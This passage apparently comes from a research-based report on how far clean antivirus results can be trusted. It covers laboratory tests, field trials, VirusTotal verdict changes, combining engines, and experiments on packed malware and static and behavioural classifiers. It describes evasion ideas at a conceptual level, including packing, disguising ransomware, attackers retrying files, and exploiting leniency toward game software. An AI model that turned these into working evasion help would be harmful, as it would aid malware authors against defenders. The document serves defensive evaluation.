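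Together, the consumer products missed 13 of 120 attempts, or 11%, compared with an average of 0.21% in the consumer malware test of March 2026. AV-Comparatives also recorded when each product caught each attack. The consumer products caught only 67 of the 120 before the file ran, and the business products caught 46 of 90. In nearly half of these attempts, someone who scanned the file and waited for a verdict would have seen nothing wrong.

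With only 15 attacks, even a perfect score leaves an upper limit of 18% on the miss rate. The attacks weren't a random sample, so this figure only indicates how little such a small test could establish. The vendors who took part also had reason to expect good results. The business test was optional, and AV-Comparatives let consumer vendors opt out before their test began, which all but those behind the eight tested products did. The laboratory writes that in its experience many consumer products don't protect effectively against these attacks, and it gives an award to a consumer product that blocks just five of the 15.

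AV-TEST's results are better. Its testers use five scenarios with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data for ransom, and five with infostealers, which copy the data. A product earns three points for stopping each ransomware attack and four for stopping each infostealer, so the maximum is 35. Partial defence earns partial credit.

| AV-TEST round | Products | Products with full marks | Lowest score |
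|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025, consumer | 8 | 7 | 33 |
| September–October 2025, corporate | 11 | 7 | 28.5 |
| November–December 2025, consumer | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| November–December 2025, corporate | 9 | 8 | 33 |

The autumn (Selinger, 2025) and winter (Selinger, 2026) rounds reported in *ATP Test* included 380 attempts in total. Three infostealers went completely undetected and stole the data, and in six other cases the product detected the attack but some files or data were still lost. That is a failure rate of about 2.4%, compared with AV-Comparatives' 11%, and both rates depend on which "targeted attacks" the testers chose to build. A points total can also hide a serious failure. Certification requires 26.5 points, so a product could miss two infostealers entirely, score 27 and still qualify.

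*Toughest Test Yet* (AV-Comparatives, 2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed another AV-Comparatives test for businesses in September 2026. This test also takes into account how far an attack gets before the product responds.

AV-Comparatives' *APT Detection Coverage Test 2026* (2026) tried real spies' tools, rather than newly built attacks, on 14 consumer products. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is an intruder who stays hidden in a chosen victim's systems for a long time. The test used 7,579 samples from 126 publicly documented groups. Every product detected more than 99% of the original samples when the testers ran them. When the testers slightly changed the files without altering their malicious behaviour, some products detected fewer of them. Detection depended less on how sophisticated the original attackers were than on whether vendors had already seen the exact file.

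### When the attacker picks the next case

In all these tests, the laboratory chooses a list of attacks and runs it against every product. A real attacker whose file gets caught can change it and try again. The scores don't include these retries, and the rule of three doesn't apply to them either, because its formula uses the same chance p of getting through for every case. That is reasonable for randomly chosen cases, but not for files like the ten in the earlier worked example, whose makers released them only after they had passed.

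The same arithmetic shows how little work it could take to find such a file. Suppose that a product stops all 200 cases in a test, and that its true miss rate is 1.5%, the highest rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence. An attacker who tries 200 random files against it has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The chance is higher for a competent attacker, who chooses files deliberately and can learn from each failure.

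A low miss rate still helps because it makes the attacker's search longer. At 0.012%, an attacker would need about 25,000 random attempts for the same chance of success. Vendors can also make the search harder. AV-Comparatives argues that keeping part of the detection on a vendor's servers prevents malware authors from adapting quickly to new rules. It also expects vendors have by now fixed many of the gaps its targeted attacks revealed, which would force an attacker to start again.

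## Scanners watched over time and on real computers

Several groups of researchers have recorded how scanners handled the files they happened to encounter, either on people's own computers or among the files that users send to VirusTotal. Detection rates were mostly lower than those the laboratories publish. It was also harder to establish which files were harmful, because the only practical way to check a large collection of real files is usually to run other scanners on them.

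### Fifty laptops in Montréal

*Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) describes a field trial modelled on clinical trials of medicines. From November 2011 to February 2012, 50 people in Montréal used identical Windows 7 laptops as their ordinary home computers. They had bought the laptops at a discount and would keep them afterwards, which the researchers hoped would encourage normal behaviour. Each laptop ran Trend Micro's OfficeScan, which updated itself and scanned the whole computer every day. Participants brought their laptops in once a month, and the researchers listed the programs that started automatically, the browser add-ons and the files that had changed, then investigated anything they could not identify.

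OfficeScan caught 95 different threats on 19 of the laptops. The researchers found another 20, on ten laptops, that it had missed, so its detection rate was 95 out of 115, or 83%. Twelve of the misses were unwanted software and seven were adware. These were all browser toolbars or add-ons that people had installed without realising it, and they did things like changing the home page or redirecting searches. The other miss was a fake antivirus program that shut down other applications and asked the user for payment details. Leaving out the unwanted software raises the detection rate to 92%. Two laboratories had given Trend Micro 98% and 99%.

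The size of this gap depends heavily on what counts as a threat, and the researchers were not sure that the adware was malicious. If the adware is excluded too, OfficeScan missed one threat and caught about 95, which is as good as its laboratory scores. A few of the 95 were also adware, so the exact figure would differ slightly. The trial is therefore better evidence that real computers collect a lot of borderline software than that laboratories greatly overstate how well products stop serious malware.

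The sample is also small. With 115 threats, sampling error alone would allow a true detection rate from about 75% to 88%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the threats came in clusters, with 28 of the catches on one laptop. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues say that the laboratory scores cover the same period as the trial, but the reports they cite date from 2013 and one is about Windows 8. Trend Micro part-funded the study of its own product, though a sponsor is unlikely to have wanted this result. The true detection rate may also be lower than the measured one, because some of the product's 95 catches may have been false alarms and some threats may have escaped both the product and the researchers.

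The trial shows how often a computer with a clean record had something wrong with it, which laboratory tests can't show. Twenty-three laptops encountered at least one threat, whether OfficeScan caught it or not, and OfficeScan raised an alarm on 19. So at least four of the 31 laptops on which it never found anything had a threat it had missed, or about one in eight, compared with one in five among all 50 laptops. Four months of daily scans without an alarm were some evidence of safety, but not very much, at least if toolbars count as threats.

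The risk also varied widely between users. Of the 14 participants who shared files over peer-to-peer networks, 12 encountered a threat, compared with 11 of the other 36. A clean result should therefore reassure the file sharers less, because their base rate was higher. People also could not rely on noticing an infection themselves, since about half of those with a missed threat had seen nothing strange.

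### The same file on a different day

Several months after the trial, Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues scanned the 19 missed files they had managed to keep, and OfficeScan still passed all of them. Vendors soon catch up with some new threats but not others, so a second scan a few weeks later is not always much more reliable than the first, though people often assume it is.

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, followed 14,423 Windows program files first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. They chose the files so that about half had been flagged by at least one engine on the first day and the rest by none. They then had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 13 months and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines.

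Only 19% of the files that every engine passed on the first day stayed clean throughout. However, more than two-thirds of the engines' 2.6 million verdict changes came from brief glitches, in which an engine switched its verdict and then switched back the next day. With the glitches removed, about 73% of the initially clean files stayed clean. The published counts also imply that no more than 6% of these files were ever flagged by two engines on the same day. A single engine that disagrees with 64 others may be mistaken, so vendors probably made serious revisions to only a small share of the first-day clean results. The share that were wrong is unknown, because Zhu and colleagues did not know which of these files were malicious.

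Most verdict changes followed an engine update. But in 15% of cases, an engine with the same version number and update date gave different answers on consecutive days, and the researchers could not explain why. Other changes came from VirusTotal's servers, which sometimes ran differently updated copies of the same engine. This seems to be why CrowdStrike's engine briefly changed its verdict on 3,739 files, a quarter of the collection, on one day. Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days to filter out glitches. They found little benefit in waiting months for all the engines to settle, because some never did, and verdicts were still changing in the last of the study's 57 weeks.

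A verdict can also disappear for reasons that have nothing to do with the file. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compares VirusTotal's reports from July and November 2019 on a small set of Android apps, ten of them malicious. Between those dates, VirusTotal dropped some scanners from its reports, including ones that had correctly flagged two of the malicious apps. Even a verdict that never changes can be wrong, as OfficeScan's was on the 19 files from Montréal. *Maat* (2020), which also concerns Android apps, calls a scanner stable if it keeps the same verdict on an app at least 90% of the time on average, and warns that a scanner can meet this standard while being wrong.

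Researchers can measure how much a later scan helps by rescanning files already known to be malicious. In *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024) took the 1,500 newest samples from MalwareBazaar, a website where security professionals share malware they have found. They collected VirusTotal's verdicts on these samples every day for 90 days. On the first day, 64% of the engines flagged the average sample. That share rose to almost 69% over the first 30 days and then hardly changed.

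If we treat these figures as the detection rates of an average engine, its miss rate fell from 36% to about 31%. Waiting a month would then lower the odds of harm after a clean result by only about a seventh. The improvement since the malware first appeared was probably larger, because the record's first day came four to eleven days after people submitted the samples to MalwareBazaar, and vendors may have worked fastest in that time. All these samples were also public, so someone who rescans a private file after a month can't count on even this much improvement.

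### What a typical engine catches

Haq and colleagues also collected VirusTotal's verdicts on 635,478 malware samples that people submitted to MalwareBazaar between September 2020 and November 2023. They sorted the samples into families of related malware and calculated how much of the 20 most common families each engine detected. The median engine detected 72%. Nine of the 87 engines averaged more than 95%, while a few detected very little of any family.

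If 1% of incoming files are harmful and false alarms are rare, a file that the median engine passes has about a 1 in 350 chance of being harmful. At the average detection rate in AV-Comparatives' online scan, the chance would be about 1 in 3,000.

Part of this difference arises because the researchers counted only a verdict of "malicious" as a detection. A scan that timed out, or an engine that could not read the file type, therefore seems to count as a miss. VirusTotal also includes engines with a narrow purpose, such as Avast-Mobile, which passed all 14,423 of Zhu and colleagues' Windows files on every day of their study. A customer choosing a well-known product for an ordinary computer would probably do better than the median. But somebody had already recognised each sample as malicious and shared it, which should have made detection easier. Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they don't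 know how representative the samples are, and that a few may be harmless.

The average also combines families with very different detection rates. On average, about 77% of engines flagged a sample from a family called dridex, but only 39% flagged one from sload, even though sload made up more than 3% of the collection. Detection improved over time for some families but showed no visible improvement for one called valyria.

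Real collections contain very few files that are both new to the vendors and certainly malicious, so Zhu and colleagues made some. They took four well-known ransomware programs, each already detected by 49 to 56 of the 65 engines, and disguised them with two commercial tools that software companies use to protect their code from copying. This produced two sets of 60 new files. They ran every file to confirm that it still did damage, and had VirusTotal scan them daily for about three months.

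Zhu and colleagues tested antivirus engines on two sets of disguised ransomware, 120 files in all, made from four original programs. By the end, about three-quarters of the engines flagged nearly everything in one set, but only a quarter did so in the other. Depending on the set, between a fifth and a half of the engines detected fewer than half of the files. Many engines were apparently reacting to the disguise rather than recognising the ransomware. When the researchers disguised two harmless programs in the same way, about three-quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the results, and a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The same engines raised almost no false alarms on 156 ordinary harmless programs. Four programs of one kind are too few to give a general miss rate, but the experiment shows that an engine can reliably detect a piece of malware and still miss a disguised copy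 months later.

### Desktop and online versions

When Imperva criticized antivirus products in 2012, vendors replied in part that the engines on VirusTotal are weaker than the products their customers use. Researchers have since compared the two directly and found that the vendors were only partly right.

For *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products* (2016), Algaith, Gashi and colleagues collected 3,605 malware samples over 31 days in 2013 with honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attacks. They sent each sample to nine vendors' full products and to the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal. The VirusTotal engine had the higher detection rate for seven of the nine vendors. McAfee's full product missed 195 samples the first time it received them, while its VirusTotal engine missed 67. AVG's full product missed only 2, while its VirusTotal engine missed 62. AVG was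 the only vendor whose full product detected everything that its VirusTotal engine did.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 36 vendors and the disguised files. The desktop and online versions disagreed on 25% of the malicious files in one set and 29% in the other. For 25 of the vendors, the VirusTotal engine detected more malware on average than the desktop version, but for 26 the desktop version's alarms were more often correct. The vendors seem to have set their online engines to be more aggressive. The desktop computers were offline in the main test, and connecting them to the internet narrowed the gap but did not close it.

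Other comparisons have favoured vendors' own scanners over the engines on VirusTotal. *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied engines that check for phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Even the best vendors missed 30% of the test sites. According to Zhu and colleagues, the vendors' engines on VirusTotal caught fewer sites than their standalone scanners. Haq and colleagues cite a smaller comparison from 2022 in which desktop products detected more malware than VirusTotal's engines.

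So a result from either version may not hold for the other. This limits what a company can learn about its own protection by uploading a file to VirusTotal. These comparisons don't refute the vendors' other argument, that a full product can still stop a malicious program once it runs, because Zhu and colleagues' desktop test involved only scanning.

### Files that no engine flags

Researchers who rely on antivirus engines to identify malware can't easily see what all the engines miss. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, came closer than most by checking whether the engines' verdicts changed over time. They built a collection of 3.2 million files for training and testing malware detectors. Each day from September 2023 to December 2024, they selected files that VirusTotal had just received for the first time and recorded the verdicts of about 70 engines within 24 hours. They looked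 the files up again at least 90 days later, and made sure that every apparently harmless file had been rescanned at least 30 days after it first arrived.

A clean result from all 70 antivirus engines can be wrong. A study covering 15 months found 6,315 files that every engine had passed at first and that five or more unrelated vendors later flagged as malware. Roughly half were ordinary 32-bit Windows programs, and 805 were PDF documents.

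Dividing the 6,315 evasive files by the roughly 1.6 million malicious files in the main collection gives 0.4%, which is not the share of malware that got past every engine, because the researchers selected the two sets differently. They took a fixed 25,250 malicious files a week for the main collection, however many had arrived, and left out near-duplicates. For the evasive files, they searched all 64 weeks and kept as many as they could.

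The count of evasive files is also incomplete because of how the researchers labeled files. They labeled a file malicious if five or more unrelated vendors flagged it by the later date and harmless if no engine did, and they discarded the unclear cases in between. Suppose 1,000 harmful files get past every engine on their first day. Three months later, five or more vendors flag 600 of them, one or two flag another 100, and none flag the remaining 300. Under these rules, the 600 would count as evasive malware, the 100 would be discarded, and the 300 would be labeled harmless. A new detector that correctly flagged one of those 300 would be marked down for a false alarm.

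This rule is sensible for most purposes. Nearly all files that no engine ever flags are probably harmless, and nobody could examine millions of them by hand. But the rule also counts any malicious file that no engine ever flags as harmless, so the number of permanent misses is zero by definition, however many there really are. The Montréal researchers partly avoided this problem by inspecting the laptops, although they too looked up suspicious files on VirusTotal.

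The same problem affects much other research. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 115 papers that used VirusTotal and found that 104 had relied on a single day's verdicts. Of the 93 that explained how they decided which files were malicious, 50 counted a file as malicious if at least one engine flagged it. A detector that scores well against such labels agrees with the engines and may miss the same malware they do.

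Joyce and colleagues' own results suggest that it does. A classifier they trained on the main collection detected 94% of the malicious files in their ordinary test set at a false alarm rate of 1%. Given one malicious and one harmless file at random from that set, a version of the classifier rated the malicious one as more suspicious 99.7% of the time. This fell to 95.4% when the malicious file came from the 6,315 evasive ones, so the classifier put the files in the wrong order about 15 times as often. It had not been trained on the evasive files, and it did worse on them either for much the same reasons as the engines did or because it had learned what malware looks like from the engines' verdicts.

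### Combining engines

If different scanners make different mistakes, using several together should leave fewer misses. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012), in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, tested this at City University London with 1,599 malware samples that honeypots captured in 2008. VirusTotal scanned the samples daily for up to 30 days with 32 engines. The researchers dropped the six worst engines, which missed more than 10% of the time, to avoid exaggerating the benefit of adding a second engine. They then calculated what every possible combination of the other 26 would have missed if an alarm from any one engine counted as a detection.

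| Engines combined | Possible combinations | Share that missed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0% |
| 2 | 325 | 25% |
| 3 | 2,600 | 52% |
| 5 | 65,780 | 87% |
| 10 | 5,311,735 | 99.9% |
| 15 | 7,726,160 | 100% |

No single engine caught everything, but 80 of the 325 pairs did. A second engine also shortens the time during which new malware can get through, because only one of the two vendors has to detect it. The evidence for these benefits comes from malware that spread automatically across the internet, which is the kind most people are likely to meet. The honeypots did not capture files that an attacker had built for one victim and checked against several engines beforehand.

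Even so, the engines' mistakes overlapped much more than would be expected by chance. At least once, 14 of the 26 engines passed the same malicious file on the same day. Each of these engines missed less than 10% of the time overall, so if their mistakes had been independent, the chance that all 14 would miss a given file would have been less than 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. The researchers examined nearly 10 million sets of 14 engines over tens of thousands of scans, still far too few to make such a coincidence likely.

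One reason is that many engines are not fully independent. Zhu and colleagues compared the engines' daily verdicts and found five groups, totaling 16 engines, whose members behaved almost identically. The largest contained BitDefender, ESET-NOD32, GData, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. Any two of these gave nearly the same sequence of verdicts on about 98% of the files, often changing verdicts on the same day. Some groups are easily explained, since ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine and Avast and AVG belong to one company. But another group included engines from Microsoft, McAfee and Cyren, which are separate companies. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) mentions earlier research that found vendors widely copying one another's labels. Zhu and colleagues are more cautious, because engines may also change together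 when they rely on the same outside blacklist.

Another reason is that some files are hard for all engines to detect. Bishop and colleagues found that their most difficult samples got past at least half of the engines on average, even among the ten best.

Suppose that each engine misses 20% of harmful files. If the engines' mistakes are independent, the chance that a harmful file passes n of them is 0.2ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. If the engines are copies of one another, the chance stays at 20%. The last column of the table shows the chance if 1% of harmful files can pass any engine, perhaps because their makers tested them against the engines first, and the engines independently miss 20% of the rest.

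| Clean verdicts | Independent engines | Identical engines | 1% of harmful files pass every engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 70 | practically 0% | 20% | 1.0% |

If 1% of files are harmful before scanning and false alarms are negligible, six independent clean verdicts would reduce the risk to about 1 in 1.5 million. Six verdicts from identical engines would reduce it only to about 1 in 500, the same as a single verdict. In the last case, the risk can never fall below about 1 in 9,900, and the other 64 clean verdicts add almost nothing to the reduction from the first six.

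VirusTotal's engines fall between these extremes. Counting each of Zhu and colleagues' five groups as one engine reduces their 65 engines to 54. Under a looser standard of similarity, 28 engines merge into a single group, which leaves 38. Even 38 overstates the number of independent engines, because those that remain still have trouble with some of the same files, and a few, such as Avast-Mobile, flag almost nothing.

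A second engine should therefore be chosen for how much it differs from the first. Bishop and colleagues found that discarding the least accurate engine sometimes made the average pair of engines perform worse, because that engine had caught things the others missed. Haq and colleagues simulated random combinations of engines on their own samples and found that most of the benefit came from the first three to seven engines.

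Adding engines also adds false alarms, at least if one alarm is enough to block a file. Neither Bishop and colleagues nor Haq and colleagues could measure this increase, because they used only malware. A company could reduce false alarms by blocking a file only when a majority of engines flag it, but in Bishop and colleagues' data, no more than about 5% of the engine combinations of any size caught all the malware under this rule. Requiring only two or three alarms reduced detection much less. Zhu and colleagues found that any requirement from two to 15 alarms worked well when the harmless files were ordinary programs. When the harmless files were disguised, they had to require at least 45 alarms for 95% of the flagged files to be malicious, and that threshold caught only about half of the malware.

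## Controlled experiments with packed programs

In a large collection of real files, nobody knows for certain which ones are harmful. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by taking programs whose status they already know, changing one thing about them and scanning them again. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, proposed judging scanners by how much their accuracy changes in such a test, because vendors build their products from different malware collections and direct comparisons are rarely fair. Packing suits this kind of experiment because it changes almost everything a static scanner can see and nothing about what the program does. The experiments show that a static classifier can judge packed programs fairly well if it was trained on the same packers. With unfamiliar packers, it may miss two in five harmful programs or flag most of the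 harmless ones.

### What a packer hides

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short unpacking routine. When someone opens the packed program, this routine runs first, restores the original instructions in memory and starts them. Honest developers pack their software to make downloads smaller, protect their code from competitors and stop unlicensed use. Game makers also do it to prevent cheating. Malware authors often use the same tools, and some buy packing as a service.

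A static scanner can read a packed program's unpacking routine and whatever the packer left alone, but the original instructions look like random data until the program runs. *ViPER* (2026) cites a 2015 evaluation which found that simple tests that flag random-looking data raise too many false alarms, because compressed archives, installers and media files look just as random as packed malware.

*When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined files that one security vendor had analysed for customers around the world. About 75% of the malicious files and up to 50% of the harmless ones were packed. The paper also cites a study of three million downloads from 2014, in which 58% of the malicious files and 54% of the harmless ones used known packers. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) reports that packing varied widely between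 malware families, with no packed samples in some and 99% packed in others.

Such counts are probably too low, because packing is hard to detect. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) reports packed data in about 24% of the programs that an earlier study had labelled as not packed. Aghakhani and colleagues inspected 20 malicious files that their own tools had labelled as not packed and found that 18 were packed.

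When 75% of malicious files and 50% of harmless files are packed, packing is only weak evidence of harm. It multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by 0.75 ÷ 0.50, or 1.5, so a file with a 1% chance of being malicious has about a 1.5% chance if it is packed. At the 2014 rates, packing is almost no evidence either way. The share of packed programs that are malicious also depends on the base rate. *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (2021) quotes 92% as the share of packed programs that hide harmful behaviour. With packing rates of 75% and 50%, that figure would be correct only for a collection in which about 88% of all files were malicious.

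### Programs of known status

Aghakhani and colleagues assembled 392,168 Windows programs. The first 50,724 came from real use in 2017. To decide which files were malicious, they compared three sources: a vendor's sandbox, a majority vote of seven well-known engines on VirusTotal, and, for some files, the labels of an existing research collection. They discarded any file on which the sources disagreed. To find out which files were packed, they ran them under two systems that detect when a program writes new instructions into memory and then executes them, and used several tools that recognise particular packers. They dropped the malicious files that seemed unpacked, which left 4,396 unpacked harmless programs, 12,647 packed harmless ones and 33,681 packed malicious ones.

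The researchers then made the other 341,444 programs by running this collection through nine existing packers and one they had written. Not every packer worked on every program. The researchers compared behaviour before and after packing and found that about 95% of the new files still did what the originals had done.

The labels are unusually good, but discarding the disputed files also removed some of the hardest cases, so the error rates may be somewhat too low. The main classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used 56,543 static features of each program, such as the sizes of its parts, the text it contains and short sequences of bytes. Aghakhani and colleagues got similar results with other kinds of classifier, including neural networks.

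### Learning the packer instead of the program

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on 3,956 unpacked harmless programs and 3,956 packed malicious ones. On new files of the same two kinds, it missed 3.8% of the malware and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless programs. But when the researchers gave it packed harmless programs, it flagged 23% of them. A developer who tested the classifier only on unpacked harmless programs and packed malware would not have noticed the problem.

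In a more extreme version, the researchers trained the classifier on harmless programs packed with four of the packers and malicious programs packed with the other five. They then tested it with the two groups of packers swapped. It was right less than 13% of the time, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to recognise the packers, which is much easier than recognising malware. A classifier trained only to name the packer was almost never wrong.

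Balancing the training data greatly reduced false alarms. The researchers gradually replaced the unpacked harmless programs with packed ones, spread evenly across the nine packers. The classifier flagged 99.8% of the packed harmless programs in the test when it had trained on none, and 16% when all the harmless training programs were packed. In the latter case, it missed 11% of the malware overall. Classifiers trained and tested on a single packer did better, missing 3% to 9% of the malware and flagging 4% to 10% of the harmless programs.

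Common packers leave some parts of a file unchanged, and other parts still vary with the original, so a static classifier has more to work with than many experts had assumed. For most of the packers, the most useful single clue in a file's headers was how much space the program sets aside for certain data. This helped to separate malicious programs from harmless ones, but it has little to do with harmful behavior such as stealing passwords. Malicious programs had larger values than harmless ones for some packers and smaller values for others.

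Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, looked more closely at what classifiers learn from the same 50,724 programs. They trained classifiers on six different mixtures of packed and unpacked files, used a tool that approximates each classifier with a simple decision tree, and inspected the most important features by hand. Between 85% and 90% of these features reflected packing, the tools used to build the program, digital certificates or stray text, and the rest related to malicious behaviour. This was true even when every training program was packed. Those classifiers relied mainly on traces of certificates, which were more common in harmless programs.

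The exact percentage is debatable because deciding which features count as behaviour takes some judgement. A certificate is also real evidence that a program is harmless, since most malware in the collection had none. But an attacker may be able to change that evidence without changing the malware. Aghakhani and colleagues note that some well-known malware, including Stuxnet, carried valid signatures.

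### Unfamiliar packers and full encryption

Malware authors often write their own packers, so a scanner in use will be given files packed in ways its makers have never seen. To simulate this, Aghakhani and colleagues trained the classifier on eight of the nine packers and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each packer.

| Packer left out of training | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
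| kkrunchy | 83% | 2.5% |
| PECompact | 47% | 2.1% |
| tElock | 44% | 2.0% |
| The other six | 5% to 17% | 3.3% to 4.5% |

The miss rate stayed below 5% every time, so the classifier's errors mainly hurt honest developers, whose programs it flagged. False alarms this common also make a clean result weaker evidence of safety. For kkrunchy, a clean result multiplies the odds of harm by 0.025 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.15. For a packer with a 4% miss rate and a 7% false alarm rate, it multiplies them by about 0.04, so the clean result is more than three times as strong even though the classifier misses more malware.

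In the next experiment, the researchers instead trained the classifier on programs they had packed in the laboratory, using all nine packers equally for harmless and malicious files, and tested it on packed programs from real use. It missed 42% of the malware and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless files. If 1 in 100 incoming files is harmful, a clean result from this classifier lowers the risk only to about 1 in 220.

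The experiment's design may explain part of the 42%. About nine in ten of the original programs were already packed, so most of the laboratory copies had two layers of packing. The classifier may have done poorly on real files partly because they usually had only one layer. On the other hand, nobody had chosen or adjusted these real files to defeat this classifier.

Training on real files and testing on laboratory ones produced almost no misses, but false alarm rates of 43% to 100%. So an unfamiliar packer can cause either misses or false alarms, depending on whether its output looks more like the harmless or the malicious programs in the training data, and a vendor can't tell in advance which it will cause.

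In the last of these experiments, the researchers used their own packer, which encrypts the entire program and attaches the same unpacking routine every time. The classifier was still right 73% of the time, but only because the harmless programs in this collection tended to be larger. When the researchers removed the clues that came from size and chose the remaining features from a balanced set, its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. A static scanner can only flag everything that comes from such a packer or pass it all, so a clean result gives no information about whether a file is harmful, much as with the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues.

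### Flagging the disguise or flagging the harm

Commercial antivirus vendors seem to have chosen to flag many packed programs. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 ordinary programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with Themida, a tool that software companies use to protect their products, and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten engines flagged 564 of the 613 as malicious.

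In February 2019 they followed this with a larger test of six engines that, according to their makers, used machine learning on static features alone. For each packer they submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless programs, depending on the engine and the packer. The published error rates imply that the engines flagged malicious programs almost equally often. The two rates never differed by more than two percentage points, and in many cases the rate for harmless programs was slightly higher.

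So for these files, a clean result from any of the six engines was practically no evidence of safety. The original programs had been on VirusTotal for more than a year, so unfamiliarity with the malware doesn't explain this. The result applies to static engines as they ran on VirusTotal in 2019. The vendors' full products might have stopped many of the malicious programs once they started running. A year later, Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their disguised ransomware, using far fewer programs but many more engines.

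The table compares four ways a vendor could treat packed files, using the earlier example of 10,000 files, 100 of them harmful. Suppose that 75% of the harmful files and 50% of the harmless ones are packed, and that the scanner catches 99% of unpacked malware with a 1% false alarm rate. The second row uses the average error rates of Aghakhani and colleagues' single-packer classifiers, and the third uses the rates from their test on real files.

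| Treatment of packed files | Harmful files that pass | Harmless files flagged | Risk in a clean file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag them all | fewer than 1 | about 5,000 | 1 in 19,600 |
| Classifier trained on the same packers | about 4 | about 380 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Classifier facing unfamiliar packers | about 32 | about 410 | 1 in 300 |
| Pass them all | about 75 | about 50 | 1 in 130 |

A scanner that flags every packed file makes a clean result very reassuring, but it also flags half of all benign software, and users soon learn to ignore its alarms. A scanner that passes every packed file avoids this problem but lets through three-quarters of the malware without examining its contents. A classifier can do much better than either if it has been trained on the packers it encounters, but malware authors can change packers whenever they like.

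Making exceptions for some kinds of legitimate software is risky too. Games are often heavily packed, so a vendor that wants to avoid annoying players has to be lenient towards files that resemble games. In 2019, researchers showed that attackers could exploit this kind of leniency to get malware past a product from the security company Cylance.

False alarms on packed software also affect new scanners, because many researchers take their training labels from VirusTotal. If its engines flag packed software indiscriminately, harmless packed programs are labeled as malware in the training data, and the new detector learns the same mistake.

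### What running the program recovers

A scanner can let a packed program unpack itself in an emulator or sandbox and then search the memory for the original instructions. Ordinary signatures and classifiers can work again on the unpacked code.

Aghakhani and colleagues explain why unpacking often fails. Unpacking tools generally assume that the whole original program is in memory at some point. That is true of simple packers, but the most complex ones reveal only a fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction. Other packed programs stop if they detect that someone is analysing them. Some monitoring methods are harder to detect, but they can slow the program unacceptably.

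A detector can also ignore a program's instructions and judge it by what it does, such as which files it opens and which other programs it starts. This takes much more time than reading a file. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, using OBELISK, a research system with three layers modelled on what vendors have published about their products. The first layer checks signatures, which takes hundredths of a second. The second is a static classifier, which needs about 0.26 seconds per file to extract the features. Files that get past both go to an emulator, which takes about 8.1 seconds per file, and a third classifier examines its records. For 10,000 files handled one after another, feature extraction would take about 43 minutes and emulation more than 22 hours.

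Harmless programs cause most of the delay, because scanners usually catch malware early but have to run a harmless program through every layer. A scanner could emulate only packed files, but half of all harmless programs might be packed. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues instead relied on the static classifier alone when its confidence was high, which was the case for roughly 80% of their test set. This made the system about ten times faster, and one version trained with the same shortcut still caught about 96% of the malware at a false alarm rate of 1%.

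Behavioural classifiers also do much worse on real computers than in the sandboxes where researchers usually test them. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used about a million records of 26,000 programs running on the computers of a security vendor's customers. The malicious programs had already got past the vendor's defences and infected people's machines.

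| Training records | Test records | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | about 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | about 49% |

Two things explain much of the gap. First, the malware that reaches a behavioural classifier is harder to detect than average, because signatures and static methods have already removed the easy cases. Kaya and colleagues estimate that this alone would lower the sandbox detection rate from 95% to about 60%. Second, programs behave differently on different computers, and a lot of malware does very little when it detects a sandbox. A classifier trained on sandbox records can learn to treat a short, uneventful record as a sign of malware, which it isn't on a customer's machine.

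A run without an alarm would divide the odds of harm by about 20 if the detection rate were 95%, but at 49% it only halves them. A last layer that halves the remaining risk is still useful. Full products may do considerably better than these research classifiers. In AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test, when the testers ran the malware that each product's online scan had missed, the average product stopped about 93% of it. But that malware was at least a month old, whereas Kaya and colleagues' samples had evaded a real product when they were new.

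### How well classifiers withstand altered files

Packing is only one way to change a file without changing what it does. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on a careful mixture of packed and unpacked files, and it missed only 5.3% of the malware. They then altered the 2,494 malicious files it had caught, and it missed 2,483 of them.

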